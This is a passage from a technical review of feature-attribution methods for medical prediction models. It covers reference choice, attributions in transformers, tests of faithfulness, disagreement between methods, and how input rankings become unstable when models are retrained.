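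Missing data also affected the attributions. About 98% of the hourly bilirubin values and 93% of the white cell counts were missing. The researchers first copied values from neighbouring hours. If a patient had no measurement at all, they generally filled in the average, which was also the reference. An unmeasured bilirubin therefore gets an attribution at or near zero, as does a measured value that was average.

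For inspired oxygen, they instead filled remaining gaps with a "normal" value, so a missing measurement can get a sizeable attribution. The paper gives that value as 0.2, but the recorded values average 50, which suggests different scales. If so, some of the attribution to oxygen may reflect a unit error.

### Zero, average, normal or missing

A made-up network illustrates the effect of the reference. It adds 2 points for every unit of blood sugar below 4, 1 point for every unit of lactate above 2, and 1 point if the patient has a lactate measurement. A patient with a blood sugar of 3 and a measured lactate of 5 scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

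| Reference | Its score | Blood sugar | Lactate | Lactate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 8 | −6 | +3 | +1 |
| Average patient (sugar 8, lactate 3, half measured) | 1.5 | +2 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Normal values (sugar 5, lactate 1, measured) | 1 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Lactate missing (sugar 5, lactate filled in as 3) | 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |

No input interacts with another here, so DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions when they use the same reference, but changing the reference changes the attributions. With a reference of all zeros, a dangerously low blood sugar appears to protect the patient, because a blood sugar of 0 would be even worse. With a reference of normal values, the decision to order a test receives no attribution, because the reference patient also had the test. The "missing" reference does show the effect of ordering the test, but it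 compares the lactate with a filled-in number.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get no attribution with an all-zero reference, even though that level would be fatal. A black reference image causes the same problem, because black pixels match the reference and get no attribution even if they are part of the diseased area. In an experiment with ordinary photographs, *Explaining a Series of Models* found that a black reference gave dark pixels little credit, while averaging over 1,000 random training images gave them much more.

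Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over references drawn from real data. With a single reference, an input that equals its reference value gets zero attribution. Averaging avoids this, but the attributions take more runs to stabilize. *Visualizing the Impact* compared this choice of references with blurred images, random noise and the image most different from the input, and did not conclude which was best.

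In medical images, a disease can itself consist of something missing. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the gullet, where the disease shows up as an absence of normal pressure waves. An all-zero reference resembles the disease and hides it. They instead used a generative model to produce a healthy version of the patient's own image as the reference, then measured how much of the attribution fell outside the annotated diseased area:

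| Reference | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 random healthy images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Healthy version of the same image | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The healthy version did best on all three datasets, though most of the attribution still fell outside the annotated area. Overlap with that area shows that an attribution looks medically right, but not that it is faithful to the classifier. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may use information from elsewhere in the image.

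This reference could also hide a shortcut. A network might rely on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, but a perfect healthy version of that X-ray would contain the same marker. Because the two images wouldn't differ there, the marker would receive zero attribution. The healthy version suits a radiologist who wants to see which signs of disease contributed, but an auditor looking for shortcuts needs references in which the marker varies.

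### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can process clinical notes and health records. They represent each token, such as a word or a test result, as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer mixes information between tokens using weights it calculates from the tokens.

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the patient's data. DeepLIFT's Linear rule needs fixed weights and its Rescale rule needs a function of one quantity, so neither covers this step. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own average and spread, causes a similar problem. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a close relative of DeepLIFT, has the same problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes how both steps stop the attributions from adding up to the correct total, and how researchers have adapted the rules. Some researchers treat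 the attention weights and the normalisation as fixed, which leaves out an input's effect on the weights. AttnLRP also passes credit through the calculation of the weights.

Including that calculation doesn't necessarily help. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared attributions with the effect of removing one token at a time from film reviews. The correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 when the researchers bypassed softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. But removing tokens one at a time is an imperfect benchmark, because it assigns zero to both signs in this section's first example.

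These rules require changes to the network's backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that analysts can implement them by modifying only the non-linear steps and then multiplying gradients by inputs. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) also removes or rescales parts of the backward pass, which improved gradient-based attributions across eight types of network without changing any predictions. Newer designs need their own rules. *MambaLIFT* (2026) extends DeepLIFT's reference-based comparison to VMamba, a recent type of image network.

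Integrated gradients needs no special rules, because it uses ordinary gradients and its attributions still add up to the difference in output between the input and the reference. However, it computes those gradients along a path between the two, which can include inputs unlike any the network was trained on. For example, the point halfway between a word's embedding and an all-zero embedding corresponds to no word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models for this reason, while taking about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own gradient method. The paper used an all-zero reference, and a better one might have narrowed the performance gap between the two methods.

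Some models have a natural reference input. For a model trained to fill in hidden words, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of the mask symbol, which has come to mean "no information here". Models that only predict the next word have no such symbol. *FRInGe* (2026) avoids choosing a reference input by defining the reference in terms of the model's predicted probabilities, but an auditor would still have to justify that reference prediction.

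The most useful recent idea for models of patient records may come from work on a transformer that analyses gut bacteria. Each token combines a species' name with its abundance. *Beyond Attention* (2026) keeps the name fixed and changes only the abundance, from the model's learned representation of zero to the observed value. An analyst could do the same for a model of blood results by keeping "lactate" fixed and changing only its value, so that the attribution reflects the result and not the name of the test. The analyst would still have to choose the starting value, and for lactate a normal or average result makes more sense than zero.

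## Testing whether an attribution describes the model

Attribution software returns numbers even when the analyst has picked the wrong reference or the method barely depends on the model. An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not it looks plausible to a doctor. Analysts usually can't check this directly because they don't already know which inputs the model uses. They therefore use indirect tests, and it makes sense to start with the ones that are easiest to run.

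### Check the sum

An analyst can add up one patient's attributions and compare the total with the model's output minus the reference output. The intensive-care patient from earlier had log-odds of 0, against −2 for the reference patient, so the total should be 2. A total of 1.6 suggests that the software used too few steps or samples. A total of 0.38 means the attributions are on the probability scale, where the patient's risk is 50% and the reference patient's is 12%. If every patient's total is off by the same amount, the analyst and the software are probably using different references.

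The check doesn't apply to LIME or Grad-CAM, because their scores aren't designed to add up to a fixed total. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from one of a network's last layers and usually discards the negative values.

Satisfying the sum rule shows little more than that the arithmetic is correct. If lactate's 1.5 and age's 0.5 were swapped, the total would still be 2. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients satisfies the sum rule but did badly at identifying important pixels in a deletion test.

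### Change an input and score the patient again

If an attribution credits lactate with raising a patient's score, the analyst can test this by entering a lower lactate and rerunning the model. Any input calculated from lactate, such as its trend over six hours, has to change with it, while the other inputs stay the same. The new lactate should be a value that a similar patient could have had, and it is worth trying several.

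An attribution fails most clearly when it gives credit to an input that never changes the score, whatever the values of the other inputs. In the creatinine example, the conditional Shapley value gives half the credit to a kidney measure that the model doesn't use. An attribution can also give zero credit to an input that affects the score, as integrated gradients did with the transplant candidate's heart score.

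Sizes are harder to compare. In Model B, the tree that scores fever and cough, a patient with both symptoms gets a score of 90. Removing the fever lowers the score by 80 and removing the cough lowers it by 90, but the Shapley values are only 30 for fever and 35 for cough. Each drop includes the whole joint effect of the two symptoms, which the Shapley value divides between them. Cough still ranks above fever on both measures.

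Redundant inputs cause the opposite problem. In the network with two warning signs, removing either sign alone doesn't change the score. An unchanged score therefore refutes an attribution only if the score also stays the same when the analyst changes the input together with its likely substitutes.

Re-scoring gives an exact answer, but only for the patients and values tried.

### Scramble the model

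An attribution that describes a trained model should change when someone destroys what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in two ways. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

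Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from Guided Backprop, which passes back only positive gradients, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Guided Backprop's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. On an X-ray, such a map would probably trace the ribs and the outline of the heart and look convincing, whatever the network had learned.

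Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the difference between the input and the reference, so the largest differences tend to get the largest attributions in absolute size, even when the slopes are random. The same should happen with blood results, so a bar chart without signs may partly show which of a patient's values are unusual.

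The shuffled-label version of the test also works for tree ensembles if the developer can retrain the model. If the same continuous inputs stay at the top of the gain chart after retraining on outcomes shuffled between patients, they probably rank high because they offer so many split points.

Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that got every sign wrong could pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that failing doesn't always rule a method out either, because the results depend on the images used. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed a modified version of the test on purpose-built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

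### Delete the top-ranked inputs

If a ranking is right, replacing the top-ranked inputs with uninformative values should reduce the model's accuracy more than replacing randomly chosen inputs. But accuracy also falls because the altered records are unlike any in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A standard image network classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network couldn't use.

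Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains new networks after each deletion. For 18 attribution methods and variants, on three collections of photographs, they deleted the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, then trained five networks from scratch on each version. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than deleting pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter. Without retraining, these three methods had appeared to work. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared attributions and the other takes their variance.

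The signs of the attributions may partly explain the poor result. If the ranking runs from most positive to most negative, pixels with strong evidence against the class come last and are not deleted. Squaring the attributions made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random.

Later benchmarks made ROAR look less reliable. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on a set of small photographs. With DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM did well. The researchers suspected that smooth maps were helping Grad-CAM, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, which then performed similarly to Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) then reported a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test,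 so choosing a method by its ROAR score could mean choosing the one with the blurriest maps.

In a table of blood results, the problem is redundancy rather than blur. If we delete creatinine in the earlier example and retrain, the new model uses the matching kidney measure instead and loses no accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that creatinine had played no part in the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an input's influence and that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one being explained. Deletion with retraining therefore shows what information the data contain, which is useful for deciding which blood tests a hospital could stop ordering. An auditor of a deployed model is better off deleting inputs in groups without retraining and filling the gaps with values from similar patients.

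### Plant an input with a known effect

An auditor can also create a case where the right answer is known. One way requires only query access to the model. The auditor flips a coin for each patient, records the result as 0 or 1, and writes a line of code that adds 1 to the model's log-odds when the result is 1. If half the reference patients have a 1, the coin's marginal Shapley value should be +0.5 for patients with a 1 and −0.5 for the rest. The other attributions should not change, apart from sampling noise.

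A harder version adds the point only if the coin shows 1 *and* lactate is above 4. If 20% of the reference patients have lactate above 4, then for a patient who meets both conditions, the coin's attribution should be +0.3 and lactate's should rise by 0.6. Any other result points to a mistake in the software or its settings. The right result shows that the software can handle these two effects, but a large network may have learned much more complex ones.

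The other way to test an attribution is to plant a known effect in the training data. Hooker and colleagues used this to check ROAR itself. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 uninformative inputs (75%) were gone.

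Data with a known structure can still mislead, because a model may use inputs that don't predict the outcome on their own. In that dataset, the same random disturbance affected all 16 inputs. The 12 "uninformative" ones carried the disturbance without the signal, so a model could use them to subtract the disturbance from the other four. An attribution that credited those 12 inputs might therefore describe the model correctly. Before using a planted input to judge an attribution, the analyst should re-score some cases with that input changed to see how the trained model responds.

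### Why an attribution can't replace re-scoring

Two made-up models use lactate as their only input. The reference patient has a lactate of 1, and the patient being explained has a lactate of 5.

| Lactate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 (patient) | 2 | 2 |

Any method that passes the sum check must give lactate an attribution of +2 in both models. But if the patient's lactate were 4 instead of 5, the score would fall to 1.5 in Model 1 and rise to 3 in Model 2. Someone who knew only the attribution couldn't tell whether the score would rise or fall.

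*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a general version of this. The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete, meaning that it satisfies the sum rule, and linear, meaning roughly that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's attributions. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere, as neural networks easily can. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

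Under these assumptions, using the attribution to infer how the model behaves for inputs close to the patient's can be no better than guessing. A rule that is right more often for some models will be wrong more often for others with the same attributions. This affects questions in an allocation dispute such as whether a lower lactate would have changed the score.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows that little follows from this about how the model responds to a change. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

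Re-scoring avoids the problem because it measures the model's response directly instead of inferring it from a summary. Running each model once with a lactate of 4 gives 1.5 and 3, which answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely first, after which repeated runs of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. However, each new value needs another run, and a question about many inputs changing together may need many runs.

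### Does the theorem matter for real models?

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are among models that hospitals use. The problem disappears for a simple enough model. If we know that a score is a weighted sum, then lactate's attribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's lactate and the reference. A positive attribution for a lactate above the reference then means that a lower lactate would lower the score.

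*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative about a model. It compares the set of models that could have produced the patient's score with the subset that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. This is limited reassurance about XGBoost, because adding up hundreds of shallow trees can produce a very complicated function.

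Simplicity alone may not be enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result that holds even for a very simple function with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing to groups of inputs, as suggested earlier for the two kidney measures.

Even in a sensible model, an ordinary clinical input can have the same attribution for two patients when raising it would move their scores in opposite directions. Potassium is dangerous when it is too low or too high, so patients with levels of 3.0 and 5.8 might both get +1 for potassium. A slightly higher level would lower the first patient's score and raise the second's. To see this difference, a reader needs the potassium values and the shape of the model's curve. Plotting potassium's attribution against its value for several hundred patients would probably show that curve, at least if potassium doesn't interact much with other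 inputs. This fits another of Günther and colleagues' results, that explanations become informative if they are guaranteed to hold across a region around the patient.

An auditor can measure how much the theorem matters for a particular model. For each of 200 patients, the auditor uses an attribution's sign to predict whether moving that input a small step towards the reference would raise or lower the score, then makes the change, re-scores the patient and checks the prediction. If 95% of the predictions are right, attributions are a reasonable shortcut for that kind of question in that model, but if close to half are right, they are useless for it.

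### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

With medical images, the most common check is whether the heatmap highlights what a doctor would point to. One dataset for this is CheXlocalize, which contains 902 chest X-rays. *SHAMSUL* (2023) reports that two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined each abnormality on them.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues used markings of this kind to compare heatmaps with a human benchmark in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). The study covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on small or complex-shaped abnormalities, and it located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. Other researchers have compared heatmaps with where radiologists look instead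 of what they mark, as in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021).

In the most informative study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network (the older standard design for images) and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They then tested both networks on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 abnormalities from the Stanford X-rays, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

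The rate depended heavily on the abnormality. The convolutional network's rate was 96.4% for an enlarged heart at the training hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a large target in the middle of the picture, so even a map that always pointed to the centre of the chest would probably score well on it.

Agreement with radiologists and faithfulness to the model are separate properties. If a network relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map highlights the marker and scores zero against the radiologists' outlines. An edge detector might highlight the border of the heart and score well, even though it has no connection with the network. Low agreement therefore has at least two possible explanations, a bad map or a bad model, and comparing maps with outlines can't show which is right. Randomising the network's weights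 can help by testing whether the map depends on them. When the final layer was randomised in Chapagai and colleagues' two networks, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 and −0.13). The original maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, though this doesn't prove that they described it correctly.

Hospitals often hope that a heatmap will at least reveal when a model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network, measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest compared with a map spread evenly over the whole image. The test included many errors, since between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities that the networks reported were false alarms.

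At the training hospital, a correct report from the convolutional network had a more concentrated map than a false alarm only 48% of the time, slightly below chance. The network's confidence ranked the correct report higher 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% and 69%. Much of the change probably reflects a different mix of abnormalities. A combined error detector calibrated at the training hospital counted concentrated maps as weak evidence of error, so in Hanoi the maps made it worse. Across both networks and all sites, the data ruled out a gain of more than about one percentage point from adding the maps to a detector calibrated this way.

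Even a perfectly faithful map could fail at this task. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence somewhere in the image, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real abnormality. Before Grad-CAM drops the negative values, the convolutional network's map adds up exactly to the network's score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. The map shows where the evidence for the score was, but it provides no independent check on whether the score is right.

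The study tested only one way of summarising a heatmap, the labels at the training hospital came from written reports and contain errors, and no radiologists used the maps to make decisions. Still, it gives a hospital good reason not to treat a plausible heatmap as confirmation. An implausible one is more useful because it suggests something to test. If the map highlights a corner of the film, the analyst can cover it with the same corner of another patient's X-ray and run the network again.

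## When methods or retrained models disagree

Two attributions for the same patient can disagree because an analyst applied two methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, to one model. The analyst can then check both attributions against that model. Attributions can also disagree because the hospital retrained its model and the analyst applied the same method to the old and new versions. Both may then be right, since each describes a different model.

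### Measuring disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). Of the 25, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 24 thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. They instead compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

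The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods rank five inputs for one patient as follows, with the sign of each attribution in brackets:

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate (+) | Lactate (+) |
| 2 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 3 | Blood pressure (+) | Heart rate (+) |
| 4 | Sodium (+) | Blood pressure (+) |
| 5 | Heart rate (+) | Sodium (+) |

The first four measures use only the top of each list (here the top four inputs), and the last two compare the order of any chosen set of inputs (here all five).

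| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs in both top fours | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Those with the same rank | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orders | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 0.80 |

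The same two rankings score from 0.25 to 0.80 depending on the measure of agreement, so a claim that two methods "largely agreed" means little unless it names the measure. For a patient who was refused a bed, the most serious difference is probably that age counts in their favour under one method and against them under the other. Feature agreement, rank agreement and both measures of order do not detect this difference.

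When a model has few inputs, feature agreement can also be high by chance. If a model has seven inputs and we compare the top fives, any two lists must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would have an agreement of 0.71 on average.

### How often methods disagree, and why

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, none of them medical. COMPAS has seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The third dataset consists of news articles and the fourth of photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a case.

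For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because KernelSHAP could calculate exact Shapley values from the 128 combinations of the seven inputs, and the researchers ran the other sampling methods until their results stabilized.

The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has more inputs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

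In the COMPAS results, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did integrated gradients and gradient times input, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. This is probably because the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies a slope by the input's value or its distance from a reference.

Suppose a score rises by 0.5 for each extra mmol/L of lactate and by 0.02 for each extra year of age. A patient is 1 mmol/L and 40 years above the reference. Lactate has the larger slope, but age contributes more to the score (0.8 against 0.5). Both rankings are correct, because the slope is the change in score per unit of an input, while the contribution is the amount that input adds to the difference between the patient's score and the reference score.

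The study shows that methods often rank inputs differently, but it doesn't show how often any of them is wrong, because the researchers had no known right answers to compare with. Methods would disagree less if analysts first agreed on the question, but some disagreement would remain because methods also divide joint effects differently, as with the transplant score that took the lower of a heart and a lung value.

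### How practitioners choose between methods

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the attributions disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its result matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

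None of these reasons involves checking the model. Intuition is an especially poor guide in an audit, because the surprising attribution may be the accurate one. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive inputs such as age and race, and suggested that the underlying data might be biased. Anyone who rejected that attribution as implausible would have missed a possible bias worth investigating.

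The paper's headline result is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements. The figure comes from a question about everyday work, answered by 14 people who had encountered the problem. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured how well each attribution matched the model. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but their answers fit the reasons people gave in the experiment.

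An analyst with access to the model can do better by re-scoring the patient with the disputed input changed, as described earlier.

### Why retraining changes the ranking

Re-scoring can't settle a disagreement between two models, because they may actually use different inputs. Suppose creatinine and urea, another kidney marker, are almost interchangeable in a hospital's data. A tree can then split on either one to separate patients by kidney function. The choice may depend on a few patients, so a model trained on a different random sample could use the other marker.

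Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that once the first tree in a boosted ensemble splits on creatinine, creatinine fits the remaining error slightly better than urea does, so later trees are more likely to split on it too. Over hundreds of trees, creatinine gets much of the credit that the two could have shared.

One simulation used five equally important inputs, correlated at 0.9. Adding trees to a single boosted model kept increasing the top input's share of the credit. The share stayed flat when the attributions were averaged across separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

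A bigger model therefore doesn't solve the problem. In their simulations, a model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible attributions of the approaches tested. Its stability score was 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary model and about 0.978 for averages over many models. These differences are small, but on a real breast-cancer dataset, averaging raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925.

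### Why no single ranking fits every retrained model

The same researchers turned this into a theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties that we might want from a ranking of inputs:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever retrained model we look at.
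- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" and "complete" have narrower meanings here than elsewhere. A faithful ranking matches the attributions, but the attributions themselves could describe the model badly. In the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" meant that the attributions add up to the output, but it doesn't mean that here.

The proof requires two models that rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Suppose creatinine ranks above urea in model 1 but below it in model 2.

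1. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Let it be creatinine.
2. A stable ranking is the same for every model, so it also puts creatinine first for model 2.
3. A ranking that is faithful to model 2 has to put urea first, which is a contradiction.

Starting with urea leads to the same contradiction with model 1. So no ranking can have all three properties. The researchers also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

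This argument shows little more than that one fixed list can't match two conflicting ones, and the paper calls its proof "deliberately simple". The practical question is when retraining produces conflicting models. If two inputs play identical roles in the data and the training software treats them alike, each should come first in half of the retrained models.

For two inputs to flip order, they must be similarly important as well as highly correlated, though the paper's abstract suggests that high correlation is enough. In data on 32,581 loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped, because age contributed about three times as much. It is unclear how similar the inputs' importance must be, because at a correlation of 0.9 and with the same gap between the two inputs' effects, the order flipped 48% of the time in one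 of the paper's experiments and never in another.

The theorem also allows a ranking of one deployed model's inputs. Sorting that model's attributions gives a ranking that is faithful and, unless two attributions are equal, complete, though it may not hold for the next version. If model 1 denied a patient a bed, it doesn't matter that model 2 would have relied on urea, because that doesn't change which inputs drove model 1's decision. The paper warns that a SHAP-based audit for discrimination can be a coin flip, but the randomness comes from training the model rather than from auditing it.

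### How often rankings flip

The main medical test used a public dataset of 569 breast tumours, with 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models and compared their average absolute Shapley values. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, correlated at 0.98, switched order of importance 48% of the time, close to the maximum of about 50%. Average concavity and the average number of concave points, correlated at 0.96, switched 42% of the time. Researchers who trained one model on these data and named one of a pair as the top predictor could easily have named the other after retraining.

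Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 37% flipped more than 10% of the time when each model had its own split into training and test patients. When all 50 models shared one split and differed only in their random seed, 23% did. The researchers attribute the difference to the test patients, over whom they averaged the attributions. But the training patients varied too, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

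The attribution software can also cause some of the apparent instability in such comparisons. To measure this, the researchers ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, each time with a new sample of 50 reference patients. About 11% of pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, compared with 4% when the samples had 200 reference patients. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs flipped that often, so most of the disagreement in that test came from the models.

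The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 swapped rank in more than 10% of the models. One such pair is enough for a dataset to count, even if neither input has much influence, so the 68% is not the share of rankings that are unreliable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more, which have many more pairs that could swap.

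The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But a pair can also cross the threshold by luck. The paper calculates a 7.5% chance of this for a pair that truly flips in 5% of models. If ten such pairs vary independently, the chance that at least one crosses is 54%. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

The rate was similar, at six out of nine, for the datasets that the researchers class as healthcare-related. But one of the nine is about software defects and another is about whether chemicals biodegrade, so this is weak evidence about medicine in particular.

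Simulations give a better reason to expect instability in hospital data, where the outcome is often rare and many tests are missing. In one simulation, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when there were equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and all 20 were unstable when there were five negative cases for every positive one. In another, deleting a random 10% of the values raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20.

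These figures describe rankings for whole datasets, but explanations for individuals can also change. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income inputs, the top reason for refusal changed for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants depending on which of 25 models the researchers explained. A hospital that retrains its triage model each year could likewise get different top reasons for similar patients before and after an update.

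### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness. The analyst trains many models independently, averages each input's attribution across them, and reports a tie when the average difference between two inputs is small compared with how much it varies. For two inputs and M models, the test is

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

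A value below 1.96 means a tie. The models have to be separate, because recalculating one model's Shapley values on resampled data doesn't change which input that model uses. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%, while recalculating one model's values left it at 18.8%.

The number of models needed depends on the pair. To keep the chance of putting two inputs in the wrong order at 5%, the paper's formula requires

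M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average difference and σ is its standard deviation between models. If the difference is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough.

The paper's summary advises that 25 or more models bring the flip rate below 1%. This was far from true for the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei:

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
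| Flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

Averaging up to ten models made almost no difference, and with 25 the pair's order still flipped nearly 30% of the time. It never flipped with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models. If they drew each group from those 50 without repeats, which the paper doesn't specify, every group of 50 contained the same models and gave the same average, so a flip was impossible. The lack of flips would then not support their conclusion that averaging had found the true order, with perimeter slightly ahead. The figure for 25 may also be too low, since two groups of 25 drawn from the same 50 would share about half their models.

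The paper's own formulas support this reading. Perimeter and area differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models. Averaging over 50 new models should still rank the two in the wrong order about 14% of the time. With 50 models, Z would be about 1.06, well below 1.96, so by the researchers' test this pair should be reported as a tie.

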